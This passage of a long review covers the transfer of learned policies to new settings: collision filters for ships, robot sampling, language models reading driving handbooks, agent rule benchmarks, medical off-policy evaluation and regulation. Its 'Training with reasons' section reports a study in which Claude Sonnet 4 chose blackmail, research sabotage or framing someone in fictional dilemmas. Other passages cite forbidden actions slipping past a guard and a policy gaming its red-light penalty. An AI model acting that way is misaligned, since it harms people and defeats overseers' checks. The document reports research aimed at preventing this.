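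The test used 600 constructed encounters and 49 from recorded traffic off the American coast. The table gives averages over ten policies of each kind. Each ten-second step in which a ship fails to stand on counts as a violation.

| Policy | Goals reached, constructed | Collisions, constructed | Violations per run, constructed | Goals reached, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision rules in the reward, no filter | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% |
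| Collision rules in the reward, no filter | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% |
| No collision rules in the reward, filter added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% |
| Collision rules in the reward, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% |
| Trained with the filter | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% |

The third and fourth rows show what happens when an operator moves a finished policy and adds a filter for the new regime. In the constructed encounters, the added filter cut the share of goals reached by almost half. Krasowski and Althoff attribute this to the filter leading the ship into states that were rare or absent in the policy's training. The recorded encounters were easier, so the filter lowered the share by only two to five percentage points. The loss from adding a filter therefore depends on how often it has to overrule the policy, which an operator can measure in a simulator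 beforehand.

The filter achieved compliance, which training alone did not. Without a filter, the ships that Müller and colleagues trained on violations still broke the rule in about a tenth of the random encounters where it applied.

### Sampling actions that are both allowed and likely

Masking is harder for policies that do not choose actions from a list. Many robot policies use flow matching, in which a neural network gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. An engineer can redraw sequences until one is allowed, which has the same effect as masking but can take a very long time if allowed sequences are rare.

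Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, use projection only to decide where to draw next:

1. Draw a sequence from the policy. If it is allowed, carry it out.
2. Otherwise, find the nearest allowed sequence and measure its distance δ from the draw.
3. Mix that allowed sequence with fresh noise, giving it a weight of n = k / (k + δ) and the noise a weight of 1 − n.
4. Let the policy turn the mixture into a new sequence, and return to step 1.

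If the draw was almost allowed, the mixture contains little noise and the next draw stays close to it. If δ is four times k, the mixture is 80% noise, and the policy may find a different solution, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. A very small k amounts to redrawing from scratch, and a very large k amounts to plain projection.

In the main test, a simulated arm had to move a cube from a shelf to a table, with obstacles that were absent from its training. Each method had 150 attempts.

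| Method | Cube placed without a collision | Collisions | Network runs per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 3.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
| Redrawing, up to 100 times | 34.7% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 6.0% | 240 |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 3.3% | 271 |

Projection rarely caused a collision. It failed mainly because moving the arm away from the obstacles often moved it away from the cube too. As in the cyclist example, the corrected movement satisfies the constraint but no longer completes the task.

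In a test where a real robot arm had to put an apple on a plate, CS-Pi succeeded without a collision in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for projection and 2 for the policy alone. The three-trial difference between CS-Pi and projection could easily be due to chance, so the simulated result is stronger evidence.

Bhattacharya and colleagues have no proof that the loop reaches an allowed sequence. After a fixed number of rounds, the program can carry out the projection instead. The program checks only the current short sequence, so the arm may end up with no safe way to continue. The hard constraints in these tests were mostly obstacles. To apply the method to a traffic law, an engineer would need a way to calculate the nearest legal movement.

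### What a filter needs

A filter enforces the rules as its predicates define them, so the predicates and the detectors or map data behind them all have to be correct in the new place. If a map stores a stop sign as a yield sign, as the Tartu map did, the filter will let the car drive through without stopping.

The filter also needs a model of what each action leads to. Krasowski and colleagues require this model to cover everything the real system could do, so that errors make the filter too strict rather than too lax. The ship filter assumes that the other vessel never exceeds 10 metres per second. Fast ferries can exceed that, so the guarantee would not hold in a strait where they operate. An operator who changes the sea area or the ship has to check the model again.

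Finally, every state that the filter lets the policy reach must offer at least one allowed action. A filter that blocks only crossing a stop line on red does not ensure this, because the car may already be too close to the line to stop. The filter has to keep the car out of the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which it can no longer avoid crossing on red, so it must limit the car's speed well before the line.

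A change in the law can break this condition. Krasowski and Althoff point out that the adjustable thresholds in their rules make it easier to follow a change in regulations, but that someone has to tune them by hand so that the ship can always comply. If the program detects an encounter too late, for example, an emergency can arise in the middle of a give-way manoeuvre. They leave to future work a proof that their thresholds avoid such conflicts.

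### Revising a plan from the local traffic code

Writing an entire traffic code as formulas would take a great deal of work, which an engineer would have to repeat for each new region. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, use the driver's handbook as it is. Their system, LLaDA, takes the current plan, the local handbook, a description of the scene and a note of anything unexpected, all in ordinary language. It then works in three steps:

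1. GPT-4, a language model, picks one or two keywords from the plan and the situation.
2. A search finds the handbook paragraphs that contain those keywords.
3. GPT-4 reads the paragraphs and writes a new plan.

Li and colleagues first search the handbook for relevant paragraphs because irrelevant ones can make the plan worse. In one example, a driver from San Francisco plans to turn right on red in New York City. The revised plan is to turn only if a sign permits it. When the same plan moves from New York to San Francisco, the revised plan is to stop completely, yield to pedestrians, and turn if no sign forbids it.

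The system needs no training, but its keyword search can miss a paragraph that uses different words, or find a rule but miss an exception stated elsewhere. The version for human drivers also responds only to questions, and a visitor who does not realise that a local rule differs has no reason to ask about it.

In a survey, 24 people judged the system's instructions in eight situations, with the relevant law in front of them. They rated the instruction as strictly following the law in about 70% of answers and as very or extremely helpful in 83%. They therefore apparently found some instructions helpful that they did not think strictly followed the law.

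Li and colleagues also tested LLaDA with a motion planner trained on recordings from Singapore. In recorded Boston scenes, LLaDA's guidance brought the planned paths closer to those the human drivers took. The test measured distance from the human path and collisions over three seconds, not whether the plans obeyed Massachusetts law.

### Questions from six countries

GeoDrive-Bench tests knowledge of the rules more directly. Ma and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about driving scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. To remove questions with the same answer everywhere, they kept each scene fixed and substituted other countries' rules. This and basic quality checks cut the set from about 17,000 questions to 5,800, and a further check left 5,053.

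Seven open vision-language models were tested without being told the country, and the table shows two of them. Perception questions are about things in the scene, such as the meaning of a sign.

| Model | Rule supplied | All questions | Perception, United States | Perception, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 57.9% | 97.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | relevant rule | 70.3% | 90.4% | 82.4% |
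| InternVL3-8B | none | 61.0% | 93.4% | 17.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | relevant rule | 77.2% | 94.9% | 95.8% |

The low Japanese scores came largely from missing knowledge rather than poor vision. A Japanese stop sign is an inverted triangle, and the models often detected the sign but didn't connect it to the rule. Asking InternVL3-8B to reason step by step without giving it the rule lowered its overall score to 57.4%.

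Ma and colleagues also gave the model either an irrelevant rule from the right country or a whole handbook in which it had to find the relevant rule. Region questions require the model to work out the country and recall one of its rules.

| Questions | Model | Relevant rule | Irrelevant rule | Whole handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.3% | 69.1% | 51.5% |
| Planning | InternVL3-8B | 81.2% | 65.2% | 82.7% |
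| Region | Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| Region | InternVL3-8B | 61.2% | 39.8% | 62.3% |

Giving a model an irrelevant rule can be worse than giving it none. InternVL3-8B averaged about 77% on planning questions with no rule, 12 percentage points more than with an irrelevant one. A long handbook made Qwen3-VL-8B perform much worse but made almost no difference to InternVL3-8B, so an operator has to test the particular model.

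These models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Ma and colleagues left out proprietary ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems would perform. Withholding the country tests a model's understanding of the scene, but an operator has no reason to withhold it, because a real car can usually determine its country from satellite positioning.

The benchmark tests question answering rather than driving. A car also has to detect that a rule applies, without a question to prompt it, and then carry out the manoeuvre. Given the relevant rule but no image, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 64.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.7% with the image. Cautious options such as slowing down or yielding are often right whatever the scene contains.

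### Distilling a handbook into the weights

Ma and colleagues also trained models to answer without a handbook. Their method, DriveOPD, uses two copies of one model. The teacher copy receives the image, the question and the country's handbook, with every country name replaced by "this country". The student copy receives only the image and the question. The student writes an answer, and training adjusts it towards the probabilities that the teacher gives to each next word, minimising the KL divergence

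D( π(· | x, q, h) ‖ π(· | x, q) )

where x is the image, q the question and h the handbook. The teacher stays fixed.

Without any rule in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 57.9% to 75.7%, and InternVL3-8B's from 61.0% to 77.3%. Differences between countries shrank by more than half. Although the student models never received the correct answers, they were trained on the same 5,053 questions used in the test, so the scores do not show how well they would answer new questions.

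Distillation puts the rules back into the weights, where they are hard to replace. The distilled models were less easily misled by irrelevant rules, but they gained little from relevant ones. With the relevant rule in the prompt, the distilled InternVL3-8B improved by about one point, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 75.7% to 71.6%. Ma and colleagues did not test what happens when a new law contradicts the distilled one. A model that relies less on the prompt might well keep following the old law.

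### Agents that follow an operator's document

Companies have a similar problem with language-model agents that handle customer requests. An airline and a shop can use the same trained agent, but each has its own rules on refunds and cancellations. Papers on these agents call a written set of such rules a "policy", which is different from a learned policy. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the agent's instructions include the operator's rules word for word. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), an agent that breaks any of these rules scores zero, even if it gives the customer what they asked for.

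A successor, τ²-bench, covers an airline, a shop and a telecom company. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides τ²-bench's tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must change the company's records correctly. An agent therefore can't do well by refusing everything, unlike a car, which can do well on some driving tests by always yielding.

Researchers now use these tests for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains agents in conversations with simulated users and tests them on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports both the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. The second figure matters more for compliance, because an agent that follows the rules in 90% of independent attempts follows them four times in a row only 66% of the time.

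Operators can also add a filter at this stage. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) uses a second model to review the agent's actions, for example to check that the agent looked up seat availability before booking. Rule violations fell from 31% to 18% of failures on τ²-bench, but excessive talking, another kind of error, rose by 17 percentage points. Reviewer instructions tuned on a different benchmark introduced errors, so the reviewer also needed adapting.

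*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains a guard on 698 simulated workplaces with written rules and tests it on 254 others. About 8% of attempts to get a forbidden action past the guard still succeeded. That may be good enough to catch most mistakes, but 1,000 attempts would produce about 80 breaches. The ship filter had no breaches because a program calculated the consequences of each action. This works only for rules that someone has turned into formulas.

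### Training with reasons

No document covers every situation, so an agent also depends on what it learned in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of teaching good conduct to Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. They tested the model on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model acted in such ways. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

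| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

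The advice transcripts were least like the test, since the AI in them only talks to a user and never acts. Yet training on them matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and produced the best overall score on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on cases like the test lowered misconduct on the test but didn't improve results on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

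They did not test compliance with an operator's rules or a country's laws. By analogy, an agent trained on one airline's refund cases might learn to handle those cases but learn little about reading another airline's rules. Examples that explain which clause applies and why might carry over better. The agent would still need the document, because it can't infer every rule, such as whether drivers may turn right on red, from the rule's purpose.

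### When the rules change overnight

A ban on turning at red lights is one of the easier rule changes to handle with a filter. If a city's ban starts at midnight, as Washington, D.C.'s did, an engineer can give the filter the date and the city boundary in advance, and it will block the first illegal turn after midnight. The policy can already wait at a red light, so the filter should do little more than add some delay.

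| Change | Filter | Rule supplied as text |
|---|---|---|
| New ban on a familiar action | Works at once, but may lead the policy into unfamiliar states | Works at once if the model finds and applies the new paragraph |
| New number, such as a wider passing gap | One new threshold, plus a check that the vehicle can always comply | One new figure in the text, which the model may apply only roughly |
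| Ban lifted | The filter stops blocking the action, but the policy may lack practice | The model can propose the action, but the driving policy may lack practice |
| New concept, such as box junctions | Needs a new predicate and detector | May work at once if the model can recognise the markings |

Text is quicker to change when a rule is new or vague, but a filter is more reliable once someone has written the rule precisely. An operator can combine them by having a language model revise the plan and a filter check the resulting actions against the most important rules. The operator then has to update the handbook and the filter at the same time. If the new handbook permits a turn that the filter still blocks, the model will keep proposing the turn and the car will keep using its fallback.

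## What evidence a moved policy needs before it is used

A policy's score in its source setting is weak evidence of how it will perform in a new one, partly because a policy changes which situations arise. Suppose a hospital finds that a model accurately predicts blood pressure for patients whom the local doctors treated in their usual way. A policy that starts a second drug hours earlier will put patients on drug combinations that the hospital has rarely used, and nobody has checked the model's predictions for those patients.

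Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, concludes that a policy's validity in a new place depends on the policy itself. The further it departs from local practice, the more of it remains untested. The same policy can therefore be fairly well tested for a hospital that already treats patients nearly the same way, and almost untested for one that treats them very differently.

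A new setting may not have the inputs a policy needs. The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning model, trained on intensive-care records, that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues tried it on emergency patients in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), the measurements it needs were often absent.

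### Weighting the target's own records

A hospital can learn something about a policy without treating anyone, by using its own records. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would do from data recorded under another policy, which here means whatever the hospital's doctors did. The simplest method, importance weighting, counts a record more heavily if the new policy would choose the recorded treatment more often than the doctors did:

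estimated return = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = the product over all decisions of π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

Here n is the number of records, Gᵢ is the return in record i, π is the new policy and π_b is the doctors' policy. In this invented example, a hospital has 100 records with one decision each, and the return is 1 if the patient survives.

| Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Doctors' probability | New policy's probability | Weight |
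|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Late | 90 | 54 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

Under the doctors, 62% survived. The estimate for the new policy is (8 × 8 + 54 × 0.22) / 100, or 76%.

That estimate depends mostly on ten patients. If one more of them had died, the estimate would have been 68%. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many equally weighted records would be as informative. Here it is about 16 for the 100 records.

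Longer treatments make the problem worse because the weights multiply. Suppose a policy always takes an action that doctors take half the time. Over ten decisions, about one record in 1,024 follows the policy throughout. That record gets a weight of 1,024, and the others get zero. If the doctors never took the action, the records contain no information about its results.

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This makes the estimate steadier but biases it when few records match.

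The effective sample size can be tiny even in a large database. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using records of 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the records, far below the 10% that Rhee treats as the minimum.

Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict future reward under the new policy. The learning algorithms' own estimates of improvement over doctors were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. But a fitted model's predictions also rely on extrapolation for treatments that are rare in the records.

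### Intervals for rarely recorded treatments

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, measured how much such guesses matter in ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that other researchers built from intensive-care records to compare treatment policies. It sorts patients into 713 states and offers 25 treatments. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations appear in the records more than 20 times, so the simulator must use made-up results for the rest.

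The default setting assumes that a rare treatment works like the average of the common treatments in that state. Another setting assumes that a rare treatment always kills the patient. A policy that picks treatments at random has a 78% survival rate under the first assumption, about the same as the doctors', and 1% under the second.

Alif and colleagues report both values as the ends of an interval. The lower end holds regardless of what the rare treatments do, since no result is worse than death. The upper end holds if the rare treatments are no better than the common ones they stand in for. Without that assumption, the upper end is higher.

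| Policy | Lower end | Upper end, no hidden benefit | Upper end, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, common treatments only | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Same method, any treatment | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random choice | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

One policy certainly beats another in the simulator if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of the other's. The learned policy in the top row certainly beats the doctors only if we assume that rare treatments have no hidden benefit. The doctors' interval is wide because nearly half of their patients receive at least one treatment that is rare for the patient's state.

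Alif and colleagues then compared many pairs of learned policies. When at least one policy in a pair used rare treatments, the records were enough to rank the two policies 6.6% of the time without the assumption and 46.3% of the time with it. Allowing a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit reduced the latter figure to 24.9%.

Another test of the method used a sepsis simulator with known dynamics. When the method was given the exact results of common treatments, none of its 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. When it estimated those results from simulated records, about one in ten was wrong. Leaving out whether patients had diabetes raised the error rate to 43.7%. The intervals account for missing treatments, but not for small samples or missing patient information.

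For a moved policy, the method would have to use the target's records. A treatment that is common in the source hospital can be rare in the target, so the same policy could have a narrow interval in one and a wide one in the other. Alif and colleagues recommend publishing the interval, the chance that the policy uses a rare treatment, and the amount of hidden benefit that would overturn each comparison. They also want benchmark developers to release the counts used to classify treatments as rare, where data agreements allow.

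### One vasopressin rule in 232 hospitals

Doctors usually treat the dangerously low blood pressure of septic shock with norepinephrine. They may add a second drug, vasopressin, but there is little agreement on when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to develop a rule for this decision, OVISS. They derived it from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

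| Records | Hospitals | Patients | Received vasopressin from doctors | Would receive it under the rule | Norepinephrine dose at start, doctors | Norepinephrine dose at start, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1 | 3,056 | 48% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Across the US | 208 | 910 | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Pennsylvania | 18 | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Doctors' habits differed widely, and those in California started vasopressin at a median of 0.14 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The rule would treat nearly the same share of patients everywhere, so it departs furthest from practice where doctors use the drug least.

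Weighted importance sampling gave the rule an estimated 31 more points of reward than the doctors, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. The test on 628 held-out patients from the source hospitals was inconclusive, with an interval of −48 to 129. In the external records, patients whose treatment matched the rule in a given hour had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

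This evidence is unusually broad, but few patients received what the rule recommends. Among the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and would also have received it under the rule, only 14% started it in the recommended hour. The association with mortality was also no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, weighted every part of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95.

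An unrecorded factor could also explain the association if it raised both mortality and the likelihood of following the rule by more than 45%. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control.

*ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges caution because the benefit is larger than expected from trials of the drug. In those trials, patients on vasopressin-type drugs had a 5% lower risk of death, with an interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. The guide adds that the drug's timing might explain some of the difference, as some earlier studies suggest.

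A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is directly testing when to start vasopressin. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, each hospital alternates between starting it when the dose of other drugs is low and waiting until that dose is four times as high. The trial could show whether earlier treatment saves lives, but it does not test the OVISS rule, which also uses other information about the patient.

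Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. The field typically lacks such trials. *Does reinforcement learning improve outcomes for critically ill* (2024), a systematic review of work in intensive care, found no study that demonstrated better outcomes for patients. Every study reported that its policy outperformed doctors, but all of these comparisons were retrospective estimates.

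### What the records leave out

Importance weighting assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. In the example with 100 patients, doctors might have given early treatment to those who looked stronger. The 80% survival rate would then partly reflect who received the treatment.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes how doctors may stop drugs that support blood pressure either because a patient has recovered or because the patient is dying and has moved to comfort care. The records often do not distinguish the two. Among patients who die in intensive care, the share from whom doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment ranges from 0% to 84% across studies. So a policy that learned what stopping a drug usually means in one hospital could be badly wrong in another.

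The reward can introduce a similar error even when the records contain the relevant facts. Rhee's reward used patients' disability three months after the stroke, scored from 0 to 6. In one version that also penalized early deterioration, fitted Q-evaluation showed a gain of 0.0101 over doctors, which would arise by chance only about twice in 10,000 tests. The result also passed a standard check for unrecorded causes.

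But disability at three months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, then rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. After the same correction to the deterioration penalty, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The correction may have removed up to about a quarter of any real benefit, but that would not change the conclusion. Even the original gain was only about 6% of the smallest difference that Rhee considers clinically important.

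The original reward would also have misled anyone choosing where to install the policy. Across the 20 hospitals, the apparent gain was larger where doctors agreed less with the policy, which would make sense if those doctors had more to learn from it. That relationship disappeared with the corrected reward.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical policy in six steps. Each depends on the ones before it and does not replace them.

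| Step | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the clinical decision faithfully? | Reasons for the states, actions and reward; review by those affected |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for rare actions, missing data, hidden causes and changes over time |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with uncertainty and simple comparison rules |
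| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests on subgroups, other rewards and shifted conditions |
| Prospective study | Does it help in actual use? | Silent trials, randomised studies, controlled introduction |
| Life cycle | Does it keep working? | Monitoring, repeat audits and a way to withdraw it |

The OVISS study reached the fourth step because it used outside hospitals and varied its assumptions but did not use the rule in care. The next kind of evidence is a silent trial, in which a policy produces recommendations for current patients but doctors don't see them. This exposes missing inputs and odd recommendations at little risk, but it can't show how doctors would respond. Zhao points out that doctors' decisions to accept, delay or ignore advice are part of what a hospital is testing. A hospital with too few nurses may also get a different result from the same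 recommendations.

According to Zhao, some principles carry over between settings. A comparison is only as good as its data and causal assumptions, uncertainty should limit how widely a policy is used, and evaluation has to follow different groups of patients over time. But a policy that worked in one hospital may not work in another, because the second hospital may document care or organise its staff differently. Zhao wants each claim to name the site, the patients, the workflow, how much authority the policy had, and the type of test.

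A new hospital is only one kind of change to test. Zhao also lists changes in calendar year, staffing, treatment protocols, data systems and the availability of treatments. A policy that passes a test at a second hospital with similar staffing and protocols can still fail at a third where these differ.

Zhao also argues that absolute clinical exclusions should not be coded only as large penalties, because training can produce a policy that violates an exclusion when enough reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty, as in the earlier example of the forbidden shortcut. In medicine, the policy may also overestimate the reward, especially for forbidden treatments, because doctors rarely give them and the records contain little evidence of their effects.

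A hospital can instead use a mask to block forbidden actions. Rhee's stroke policy proposed treatments that violated clinical guidelines about 6% of the time, and the mask blocked all of them.

### Waymo in London

Regulators of self-driving cars have to judge systems that did well somewhere else. Waymo was already running driverless taxis in 11 American cities when it prepared to enter London. Its driving system combines several methods, so its record doesn't show how well reinforcement learning works on its own.

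Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving vehicles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are tired or drunk. It is also a vague legal standard, like those discussed earlier, and doesn't specify a crash rate or a number of test miles.

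Test miles in the target city could hardly show before launch that a fleet is as safe as careful drivers. If careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. That would take 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, about eight years. A regulator therefore has to combine miles from elsewhere with tests of whatever differs locally.

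Koopman's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* draws on an interview with Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi. Besides driving on the left, Waymo had to deal with differences between cities in sirens and in what solid and flashing lights on emergency vehicles mean. The cars have to recognise police officers and their hand signals, and in unclear cases they can ask a remote operator whether a person has the authority to wave them through a red light. Waymo also collected data on where passengers want to get out near a pub and how long each road takes to drive.

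The company introduced the system in stages. Its cars began testing in London in autumn 2025, and in 2026 it let the software drive on public roads with trained specialists behind the wheel. Panigrahi said the passenger service would start with a few cars in a small area and then expand.

During testing, residents of a narrow street in Shoreditch complained that Waymo's cars kept reversing down it at night. Panigrahi said that the cars were collecting data, that few passengers would ever request a ride there, and that Waymo now had enough data to avoid the street.

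Waymo had driven more than 170 million autonomous miles by mid-2026 but had not yet opened a commercial service in London. The government began accepting applications for self-driving passenger services in May 2026. Waymo also needed approval from Transport for London, which had raised concerns about congestion and the effect on existing transport.

### Declared conditions and planned changes

Starting in a small area limits the operational design domain, the declared conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as the type of road, the area, the speed, the weather and the time of day. In the terms of a contextual MDP, the developer declares a set of contexts and has to provide evidence only for those. The car must also detect when it is about to leave them and respond safely, for example by stopping. British law likewise allows the government to authorise a vehicle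 for particular places and circumstances.

Regulation 157, the first binding UN regulation on cars that drive themselves, originally covered only lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. Countries that apply the regulation accept one another's approvals, but the car must still obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in, so its driving policy may need changes even where its approval is accepted.

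UN working groups have since drafted broader rules for automated driving systems. Under these rules, the manufacturer declares the road conditions rather than working to one fixed set, and supports that declaration with a safety case, an organised argument backed by evidence. Regulators also examine how the company manages safety and monitors its vehicles after launch.

If regulators require a new application for every update to an approved system, a hospital may have to keep using a policy that no longer suits its patients. But the system in use will soon differ from the one that was tested if updates need no approval.

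The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans. Congress gave it the power to approve such plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for medical software that uses AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- the methods for making and testing them, including the data and the results that an update must achieve;
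- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make an approved change without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The guidance allows changes to differ from one clinical site to another, so a plan could in principle cover retraining for each new hospital. But the device must stay within its intended use. Moving a model from intensive care to the emergency department could fall outside that use, and the missing measurements that Nauka and colleagues found suggest why a regulator would want to review the model again.

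### Reward reports

An outsider can't evaluate a moved policy properly without knowing what its developers rewarded. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes documenting this in a report that covers what the system is meant to optimise, why the designers chose that reward and what alternatives they considered, who the system affects, how it was evaluated, and when someone should review it. The designers update the report as the system changes, because a policy that keeps learning can alter the conditions that justified its original reward.

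Such a report could have shown whether Gigaflow's reward penalised running stop signs, which Sisask and colleagues could not determine. An American operator could have learned from a report on the Tartu policy that its reward ignored stop signs. A report on the stroke policy could have led a doctor to ask how much of the three-month outcome depended on the treatment.

Zhao proposes a similar record for medicine, called an evidence card, which also states the highest step on the ladder that a policy has reached and the conditions that would make the policy unacceptable. Neither document can list a flaw that its writers have not found. For example, the designers of the Tartu policy could have described their red-light penalty accurately without knowing that a car could avoid it by driving around the end of the line.
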